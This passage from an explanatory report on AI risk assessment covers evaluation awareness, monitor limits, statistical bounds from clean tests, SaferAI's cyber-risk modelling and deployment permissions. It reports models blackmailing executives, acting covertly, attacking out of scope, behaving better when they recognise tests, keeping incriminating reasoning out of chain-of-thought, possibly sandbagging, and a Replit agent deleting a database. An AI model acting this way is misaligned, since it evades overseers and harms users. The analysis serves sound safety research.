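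The rate in the last row is the closest to one from actual use. At 0.063%, ten million similar tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags. But it covers only OpenAI's staff, whose tasks and permissions may differ greatly from those at a hospital or a bank.

The number of flags could have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the checker missed more misbehaviour in the newer model. The checker identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. The checker would probably still notice an openly destructive action.

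A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects more broadly to drawing conclusions about alignment from flags on mundane tasks. The criticism is fair if the question is whether a model would try to seize power, since debugging notifications offers few opportunities to do so. But mundane tasks are the right ones to test when a company is deciding whether to let an agent debug its notifications.

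### When the model recognises the test

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's chain of thought mentions being in a test. In one experimental run in the anti-scheming study by Apollo and OpenAI, that rate rose from about 2% to 20.6%. Apollo later found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At GPT-6 Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

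Models often behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. That comparison alone can't show that recognising the test caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways. Schoen and colleagues tested for a causal effect by editing models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test and rarer when they added them.

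A model that thinks nothing is real may instead be more careless. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. But in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope, so a model's belief that nothing is real doesn't make it safe.

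Removing the runs where a model mentions a test is only a partial solution. When OpenAI left out the replayed tasks where either model had done so, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the original 53%. So test awareness that the models put in writing doesn't seem to explain the gap. But this filter can't remove cases where a model recognised the test without writing that down, and GPT-6 Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

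Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because awareness was high and Apollo had three days for testing. Transformer, a publication about AI, also quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the model could pass many of the published tests even if it wasn't aligned. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model is misaligned. The tests are weaker evidence than their scores suggest, though the failures they found still count as evidence.

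### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.3%. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound.

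Testers who see no failures in 1,000 tests can't tell whether the true failure rate is zero or 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the upper bound from 0.3% to one failure in 10 million uses, they would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

A failure rate estimated from only a few failures is similarly uncertain. Model M failed once in 2,000 tasks, an observed rate of 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.28%. Company C could therefore see more than five times as many hidden flaws as the observed rate suggests, even if the test result was not remarkably unlikely.

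The bound applies only if the tests resemble the uses. In Apollo's research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that bound. The bound is correct for prompts that explain the harm, but many real users won't include that explanation.

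Repetition can make a set of tests look larger than it is. A thousand runs of the same ten scenarios may give a precise rate for those ten but little information about an eleventh. Evaluation awareness also reduces the number of useful tests. If a model behaves well in 400 of the 1,000 tests only because it identifies them as tests, the other 600 give a bound of 0.5%, provided they are otherwise typical. If it identifies all 1,000, the clean result gives no bound on how it behaves when it treats a situation as real.

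### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at AISI compare work on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They recall the excitement when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

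Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has made similar mistakes. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human-like intentions. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing for the model.

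Summerfield and colleagues argue that results from staged scenarios may seem alarming mainly because of the frightening story around them. For example, researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend dessert A while saying that dessert B is better. The model might waver between the instructions in both cases, but nobody would call the dessert result a threat to humanity. They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict what the actor will do off stage.

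One reply they consider is that an anecdote is enough when the worst case would be catastrophic. They accept that anecdotes can reveal a possible danger, but say that only repeated tests can show whether a stable tendency is behind it. For example, a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out might be cheating or might have made a mistake. Another reply is that models improve so quickly that the results would be out of date and useless if researchers waited to run every control condition. They partly concede this, but argue that the field now puts too much weight on speed.

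Their answer to the objection that scheming can be part of following instructions is less convincing. They say this would be much less worrying, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. But real instructions are often vague or conflicting, and a model that tries too hard to finish its task can still harm outsiders. For company C, the cause of the behavior matters mainly because it affects the remedy. Clearer instructions may fix an overeager agent but won't reliably fix one that is hiding an aim of its own.

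The criticism applies most strongly to the blackmail percentages. Anthropic and OpenAI accept the general point about realism. When they tested each other's models in 2025, both stressed that such artificial stress tests don't necessarily reflect real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

AISI's 2026 simulation meets several of the objections, because AISI put three models through the same situation, counted the results, and varied the instructions to measure their effect. Simulations are also no longer the only evidence that unrequested attacks are possible. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The simulation still can't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, because few users give a model an almost impossible hacking challenge with its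 safeguards off.

Basing a test on past incidents makes the scenario more believable, but a model could pass such a test because its failures are new. Help Net Security quotes AISI's warning that a full assessment would have to detect failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

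## Putting numbers on a pathway and combining them

A test might show that in 30 of 100 attempts, a model can hide a flaw that reviewers miss. That rate isn't enough to estimate the expected harm, which also depends on how often the model tries, what happens at the other steps in the pathway, and how much damage a success does. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for combining such numbers, along with results for its nine cyber attack scenarios.

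### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues describe the method as follows:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Split each scenario into parameters, which are quantities that people can estimate separately.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, to serve as indirect evidence about the parameters.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
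6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For misuse, the parameters fit into one formula:

Annual risk = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Actors and attempts are separate because AI could attract new criminals without making existing ones any faster, or the reverse.

An attempt succeeds only if all its necessary steps succeed. If the steps are *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, then:

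P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that", so the third term is the probability that step 3 succeeds given that steps 1 and 2 have. The formula is correct for any chain of events, whether or not the steps affect each other. To keep the questions simple, Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. This gives the same answer if no step can succeed until all the earlier ones have. Real intruders sometimes change the order, so the simpler version is an approximation.

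### Ransomware against a small company

SaferAI published its full baseline calculation for one scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom.

To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 individuals and groups who use ransomware supplied by other criminals. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. This gives about nine groups, which they rounded to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

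They estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. A group's working hours suggested 150, records of past successes suggested 350, and the income a group would need to stay motivated suggested 400. They chose 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

They then estimated how often each step succeeds without AI:

| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
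| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Find the important files and systems | 85% |
| Move to other computers | 65% |
| Gather the data | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malicious software | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| **All nine steps** | **6.4%** |

Finally, they estimated the harm. They assumed that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million. The baseline risk is therefore:

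10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Readers can use the working to find weak points in the estimate. For example, the 350 attempts came from data on successful attacks, because criminals rarely publish their failures. The researchers took three or four successes per person per year and assumed a success rate of about 10%, although their own steps multiply to 6.4%. The final model gives each group about 13 successes a year (200 attempts × 0.064), whereas the historical figures suggest about 35, which would make the annual risk about $280 million. The researchers chose the lower figure because they doubted that ten people could manage 350 attacks, but this choice changes the answer almost threefold.

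They also compared the result with outside data. In the model, each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If all roughly 3,000 people in this criminal business earned at the same rate per person, the total would be about $600 million, compared with one estimate of $813 million for global ransom payments in 2024. The two totals are close enough to be reassuring about the order of magnitude, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the model, and a model with twice as many attempts and half the success rate would have passed the same check.

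In another check, the SaferAI team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three. This is modest evidence that reviewers notice bad numbers, though it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

Baselines will probably become harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that as criminals adopt AI, attacks carried out without it will be harder to find.

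### Asking experts what AI would change

SaferAI used two benchmarks with 40 tasks each for its key risk indicators. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. It then asked experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to succeed at a given step if one of these tasks were the hardest the model could reliably solve.

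The answers link each level of ability to a level of risk. When a new model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest chosen task it solves and look up the estimate without asking the experts again. But the scale ends at the hardest chosen task, so it can't distinguish between models that solve every chosen task.

Asking for estimates in a structured way like this is called expert elicitation. In SaferAI's procedure, experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons with each other, and then answer alone again. The discussion gives them a chance to notice that they interpreted a question differently or that someone else knows a relevant fact. The researchers combine only the second set of answers. For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the range helps reduce overconfidence.

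The procedure takes a lot of time. Experts had to estimate the ransomware model's ten parameters at five levels of ability, so each expert answered 50 questions per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Experts willing to spend weeks on these estimates may not have typical views about how AI affects crime.

The nine experts worked only on ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

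The links between benchmarks and parameters are sometimes weak. Solving BountyBench tasks is clearly relevant to breaking into a company's software. But the researchers used Cybench as the indicator for ransom size because it includes cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen criminals' negotiating position. They acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. An expert who estimates ransom size from Cybench performance is mostly guessing what else a model with that level of skill could do.

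### What the models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. The two benchmarks are an especially indirect indicator for this estimate because neither tests how well a model can trick people.

For ransomware against large companies and espionage by a highly capable state, the estimates fell below the baseline. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the average even when their best guess barely changed. The apparent fall in risk is therefore partly an artefact of how the ranges were produced.

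No single parameter explained the increases across the scenarios. AI sometimes helped mainly by adding attackers and sometimes by making each attack more likely to succeed. This is a reason not to judge an attack scenario only by how much a model improves technical skill.

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The totals sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Multiplying the estimates can compound their differences. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), even if every probability matches exactly.

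The human estimates also had problems. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. With only nine experts, one unusual set of answers can shift the average substantially.

The result also depends on how the simulation combines experts. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value from that expert's range for each parameter, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it triples all four factors in the risk formula. Under their estimates, AI multiplies the total risk by 1 and 81 (3⁴) respectively, for an average of 41. Averaging the two experts' answers for each factor first would give 16 (2⁴). Keeping each expert's answers together preserves a coherent view of the world, but the average then depends mostly on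 the most alarmed expert. In the human results, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values.

An average can also hide the difference between a steady loss and a rare disaster. Losing $100 million every year has the same expected annual cost as a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, but a government might prepare for them very differently. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses and recommend modelling them separately.

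Other simplifications raise the estimates. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Because some simplifications raise the estimates and others lower them, the totals are neither upper nor lower bounds.

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the results more useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risk to deal with first. Even these comparisons are safer within a scenario than between scenarios, because the simulated experts may have underestimated some attacks much more than others.

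### Numbers for a system acting alone

SaferAI's researchers believe the method would also work for loss of control, although they have only tested it in depth on cyber attacks. When an AI system itself causes the harm, there is no baseline without AI, and the number of criminals no longer matters. The analyst instead needs to know how often the system has an opportunity to cause harm and how often it takes it.

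Suppose company C gives model M 10,000 coding tasks a year. M tries to hide a flaw in 1 of every 2,000 ordinary tasks, and reviewers miss the flaw in 30% of those attempts. The expected number of flaws that get past review is 1.5 a year (10,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.3).

This calculation multiplies a propensity by a capability, but the two figures come from different situations. Testers measured the 30% by telling M to hide flaws. If M hides flaws unprompted mainly in long, complicated updates, which reviewers are also worst at checking, then the two steps aren't independent and more than 30% could get through.

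### When steps share a cause

If a pathway has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole pathway has a 3.1% chance of success (0.5⁵).

Now suppose that half of all target companies neglect their security. Against these companies, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and against the others, each succeeds 10% of the time. Someone who studies any one step across all the companies will still find a 50% success rate. But the whole pathway now succeeds about 29.5% of the time:

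½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

That is more than nine times the independent estimate, although no step has become more likely overall, because early successes are evidence that the company neglects its security. Once the first step succeeds, the chance of neglect is 90%, so the second step has an 82% chance of success (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The correct conditional probabilities for the five steps are about 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. To get the right answer, an analyst has to multiply these instead of using 50% for every step.

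A second route to the same harm also raises the total probability. If routes A and B are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The table gives the probability that at least one succeeds when both routes have five steps at 50% each, with and without the hidden factor.

| | All steps independent | Steps share the hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 3.1% | 29.5% |
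| Two routes | 6.2% | 41.6% |

The second route nearly doubles the risk if the steps are independent, but it adds proportionally less with the hidden factor, because a company that stops one route will probably stop the other too. Many unlikely routes can still add up. For example, ten independent routes at 3.1% each give a total risk of about 27%.

Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. A ransomware group that copies more data can make a stronger threat, but the large transfer may set off an alarm. If success at one step makes a later step harder, multiplying the steps' overall success rates overestimates the risk.

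SaferAI's method accounts for one important common cause, the model's capability. Experts estimate each step for a model with a particular benchmark score, so a more capable model can raise several probabilities together. But the team doesn't model other connections, such as more criminals attempting attacks when success becomes more likely. If testers fail to get a model's best performance, or the model deliberately underperforms, every parameter that depends on its test scores may also be wrong in the same direction.

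### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain events affect one another, with probabilities attached. Each event is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to each event it directly influences. In the five-step example, an arrow would run from "neglected security" to each step. When the analyst records that the first step succeeded, the probability of neglect rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of the next step rises from 50% to 82%.

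In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when AI makes a cyber risk unacceptable. They argue that many existing thresholds rely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence. A network could combine test results with information about attackers and defences to show how close the risk is to a numerical limit. They illustrate the approach with phishing, where AI can write more convincing messages and send more of them, but can also help detect them.

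SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, and differ from the Berkeley team's mainly in what they include. SaferAI models an attack's steps in detail and leaves defenders' responses to later work. The Berkeley team focuses less on individual steps and more on the causes around the attack, including defences. SaferAI's approach seems better for finding the step where a safeguard would help most, while a broader network is better for asking whether improved defences would keep pace with improved attacks.

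Each yes-or-no cause added to an event doubles the number of probabilities analysts must estimate. An event with three such causes needs eight, one for each combination, and an event with ten needs 1,024. The workshop paper adds that accurate values are hard to elicit when there is little historical data, and that a standard network can't contain loops. Such a network therefore can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Analysts can break the loop into separate time periods, but they then need estimates for each period.

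An analyst who uses a network can still leave out a cause. If the diagram omits neglected security, the five steps will look independent, and the calculation will give 3.1% as before. The workshop participants reached no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and results from different kinds can be hard to compare.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people often make an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and multiplying the probabilities. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He says people forget to update their view after assuming the earlier stages happened, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook other ways the event could happen.

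His best-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the first four stages would have suggested that voters liked him more than Silver had assumed, so it would have been reasonable to give him a much better than even chance at the fifth.

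Nate Soares, then the institute's director, made a similar criticism of Carlsmith's six-premise argument, and his own estimate of the risk was more than ten times Carlsmith's 5%. His 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, instead lists things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. The choice of structure can change the estimate a lot. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 33%, but if survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 67%.

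One reply is that multiplying the probabilities is valid, because each of Carlsmith's is conditional on the earlier premises. A critic who thinks 5% is too low should say which premise should have a higher probability, or describe a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Soares disagreed with Carlsmith about the substance of the argument as well as its structure.

Another reply is that Trump's victory is only one case. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and people are more likely to remember a long-shot candidate who won than the many who lost. To show that multi-stage estimates are usually too low, someone would have to collect many of them and check how often the events occurred. People could also misuse the label to dismiss any argument with many steps. A burglar who must get past a fence, a guard, a dog and a safe really is less likely to succeed than one who only has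 to climb the fence.

The criticism still identifies a real weakness, because small errors in the same direction accumulate over a long calculation. In SaferAI's ransomware model, adding five percentage points to the probability of each of the nine steps would raise the chance of success from 6.4% to 11.7%. Few experts could tell whether a step succeeds 60% or 65% of the time. A simple check is to estimate the probability of the harm and the probability of avoiding it using separate chains. If the two don't add up to roughly 100%, at least one of them is wrong.

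### When detail makes a story seem likelier

People who read a detailed story instead of multiplying its steps often make the opposite mistake and rate it as too likely. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the next year's events. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47% compared with 0.14%), although the second event can't happen without the first.

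Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. A threat model can have the same effect. "An AI agent damages a company" may sound vague and improbable, while a story with a hurried reviewer, a stolen password and a disabled alarm sounds believable, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

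Detail can also raise an estimate when it lists alternatives rather than steps. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total was 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when the researchers asked about accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately.

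This unpacking effect can sometimes improve an estimate. Natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths in the United States, so the longer list brought the students' estimate closer to the truth, but it made their estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. A list of possible causes can remind people of ones they had forgotten, but it can also draw too much attention to each item.

An analyst can therefore push an estimate in either direction by choosing how to present the same threat. Splitting a route into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower the estimate, while describing the route as a vivid story or splitting the threat into many alternative routes tends to raise it. Someone comparing two risk estimates should check whether the analysts divided up the threat in the same way, because a difference in format could explain part of the gap.

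### How finely to divide a pathway

Smaller steps are easier to measure, but dividing a step can lose some of the ways it might happen. Suppose reviewers miss 30 of 100 hidden flaws. To find out why, the security team splits this step into two causes: the reviewer didn't read the changed lines, or read them without recognising the flaw. These account for 22 of the misses. In the other eight, the reviewer noticed something odd but approved the update anyway because of a deadline. The more detailed model leaves out those eight, so it gives a miss rate of 22% instead of the measured 30%.

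Finer divisions also create more possible connections between parameters. With *n* parameters, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume the parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified".

The ransomware model's ten parameters form 45 pairs. If SaferAI split each parameter in two, there would be 190 pairs, and each expert would have to answer 100 questions per round instead of 50. Most of the extra answers would probably be guesses. It makes more sense to split only the steps where the extra detail would change what someone does. If company C learns that reviewers are approving suspicious updates because of deadlines, it can change the deadlines. Splitting "encrypt the files" into five steps would help only if it revealed a new place to stop the attack.

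## Applying a threat model to one deployment

SaferAI's ransomware figures describe a typical small company. Company C can't use them to decide whether to leave its coding agent running overnight, because the decision depends on what the agent can reach, what it may change without asking, and who will be awake. A deployment analysis adds these facts so the analyst can work out which steps of a pathway could happen.

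### What the analyst has to find out

For almost any pathway, the analyst needs answers to eight questions:

- What is the model for?
- Who uses it, and who else can put text in front of it? Anyone who knows an email agent's address can send it instructions.
- What data can it read?
- What tools does it have?
- What may it do with those tools without asking?
- How many copies run at once?
- Who checks its work, and do they check before or after it acts?
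- Which other systems act on its output?

The number of copies is easy to overlook. Model M tried to hide a flaw in 1 of 2,000 ordinary tasks. At that rate, one copy doing 20 tasks a day would try about once every 100 days, but 500 copies would together try about five times a day. The copies may also fail together. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes common mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. If company C has one copy of M review another copy's code, the reviewer may miss the flaws that the writer tends to produce.

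"A human in the loop" is too vague an answer to the question about checks. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, lists nine roles such a person might have, including correcting mistakes, taking responsibility and slowing the process down, and warns that an undefined role obscures the risks. Someone who takes responsibility for a decision may have no power to stop it. In AISI's simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission but received only an automated reply.

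AI companies' safety frameworks are of limited help with these questions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk can come from an AI system or from the context in which it operates, but many companies' frameworks focus mostly on what the model can do and tends to do. Whoever deploys the model therefore has to examine the context.

### Context, affordances and permissions

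Researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control and how much of each would be dangerous. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore focus on the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which an organisation can already change.

The deployment context consists of the model's use and its environment. A model that only transcribes old military documents carries much less risk than one in a targeting system, although the military uses both. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and is likely to spread before people can respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

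For each affordance, the organisation asks whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it. It then grants the fewest permissions that still allow the system to do its job, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. A system can act only if it has both the affordance and the permission. For example, it can post on a social media site only if it can open the site and is allowed to post there.

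A permission is a real limit only if software enforces it. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system on the coding platform Replit that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. The instruction did not remove the system's access. If software had blocked the deletion, the database would have survived even though the system ignored the instruction.

Their worked example is an assistant that manages somebody's email. At first, it can use the email account, the calendar, the user's files and the internet, and it may read, send and delete emails and download attachments. Stix and colleagues suggest changes such as these:

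- Remove internet access, which the assistant doesn't need for answering emails.
- Let it archive emails but not delete them, so that the user can always get them back.
- Replace access to all the user's files with access to one folder that only the user can fill.
- Show it when the user is busy, but not what the appointments are.
- Block attachments, or allow only less risky types such as PDFs.

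The example leaves out attackers who hide instructions in an email, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. That is a big omission for an assistant that reads whatever strangers send. Most of the changes would still limit what an attacker could steal, but the assistant has to read and send emails, which is enough to forward a private conversation to a stranger. The user could approve every email before it goes out, but someone who approves 80 a day will probably stop reading them.

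Bengio and colleagues use a similar list: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with, and access is close to what Stix and colleagues call affordances. For example, an AI with access to cloud computing might be able to rent more computers or copy out a model's weights, while a customer service chatbot can't do either. Stix is one of Bengio's coauthors, so the similarity isn't independent support for either list.

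Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that allows it. Limiting permissions addresses only the deployment environment.

Stix and colleagues expect such limits to become harder to maintain. A restricted agent does less work, so a company whose competitors grant broad permissions will be tempted to do the same. A more capable system might also persuade people to give it more access, or find a way around the limits. A more immediate problem is that an agent may have a hundred permissions, and neither list helps an organisation decide which to examine first.

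### Working back from wrong answers

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes using a model's mistakes to prioritise mitigations. An organisation tests the model on questions that resemble its real work. For each wrong answer, it lists the affordances and permissions the model would need to act on that answer. It then withholds those that a wrong action needs and the right action doesn't.

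In their example, an intelligence agency uses a model to help classify documents. An analyst who is cleared only for secret material asks for a summary of 11 pages of notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have a classification mark and others don't. The model has four options:

- Mark all the unmarked lines top secret, and leave them out of the summary without telling the analyst.
- Mark them all unclassified and use them in the summary.
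- Leave them unmarked and use them in the summary.
- Suggest a mark for each line, leave those lines out, tell the analyst, and ask a human to confirm the marks.

The last option is correct. Marking everything top secret restricts information that may not need restricting, and the other two options could reveal top-secret material. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the model might have and conclude that the agency should withhold two: adding marks to the notes and summarising unmarked lines. The model could still do the job properly by suggesting marks and flagging the unmarked lines for a human.

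The method takes few resources, and an organisation can use it without waiting for researchers to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. But the example is only an illustration and includes no results from a real model. Pistillo and colleagues accept that the method has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, including that models can recognise a test.

The method is less useful when the right and wrong actions need the same permission. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to make payments whether it pays a supplier or a fraudster, so the organisation cannot withhold that permission without also stopping legitimate payments. It could divide the permission more finely, such as by allowing payments only to existing suppliers, or require a second person's approval. The method also depends on having wrong answers to work back from. If a model answers every question it is asked correctly,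 the organisation has none, even if the model would fail on a question that nobody thought to ask.

### Defining where a system is meant to work

Makers of self-driving cars specify a car's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive properly, such as the type of road and the weather. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow.

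Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes defining such a domain for AI systems in general and assessing risk separately for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf thinks it would be equally unproductive to begin by evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

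Khlaaf's basic list has five categories:

- the application
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the points where an attack or a fault could enter
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- assets, such as data, money and computers

Khlaaf's list includes protected characteristics, which prompts an analyst to consider whom a mistake would hurt. The framework of Stix and colleagues does this less directly. But Khlaaf wrote in March 2023, before AI agents were common, and the list has no category for permissions.

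The boundary of the domain is harder to enforce for an AI assistant than for a car. A car's sensors can help it detect snow. An office assistant might move from summarising a contract to negotiating one within a single conversation, without anyone noticing that it was no longer doing what it was designed for. To enforce the boundary, the organisation would have to turn it into limits that software can check, mostly permissions.

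Shanghai AI Laboratory's scheme describes a threat by its deployment environment, its source and the capability that makes it possible. Listing the source separately would help company C distinguish an outsider's hidden instructions from the agent's own aims. But the environment can be hard to cover in practice, partly because deployments differ so much in their tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's evaluations in seven risk areas, but lists advanced tool use among the abilities still to be assessed, because methods are limited or standard benchmarks are lacking.

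### One model in three places

Suppose model M works in three settings. It answers questions as a public chat assistant with no tools, writes code inside the company that developed it, and answers letters for a public agency that pays benefits, where it can access the records of two million people.

The pathway to sabotage or data loss has the same five steps in each case:

| Step | Chat assistant | Coding agent at M's developer | Agent at the benefits agency |
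|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M goes wrong because of its own aim, a hidden instruction or a mistake | Open | Open | Open, and any member of the public can send it instructions |
| 2. M reaches valuable code or records | Closed, except for what users paste in | Open | Open |
| 3. M changes, deletes or sends them | Closed, unless a user acts on its advice | Open | Open |
| 4. Nobody stops it | Open if the user doesn't check | Open if reviewers miss it or M can skip review | Open if staff check only a sample |
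| 5. Nobody can undo the damage | Depends on the user's backups | Open if later work builds on the flawed code | Open, because nobody can take back leaked records |

The chat assistant has no permissions that could be withdrawn, but it can still cause data loss if it suggests a command that deletes files and the user runs it. The user's permissions limit the damage in that case. An employee who can't delete the company's main database won't delete it by following M's bad advice. To estimate the remaining risk, an analyst would need to know how often M gives destructive advice and how often people follow it without checking. The tests of M's coding don't measure either rate.

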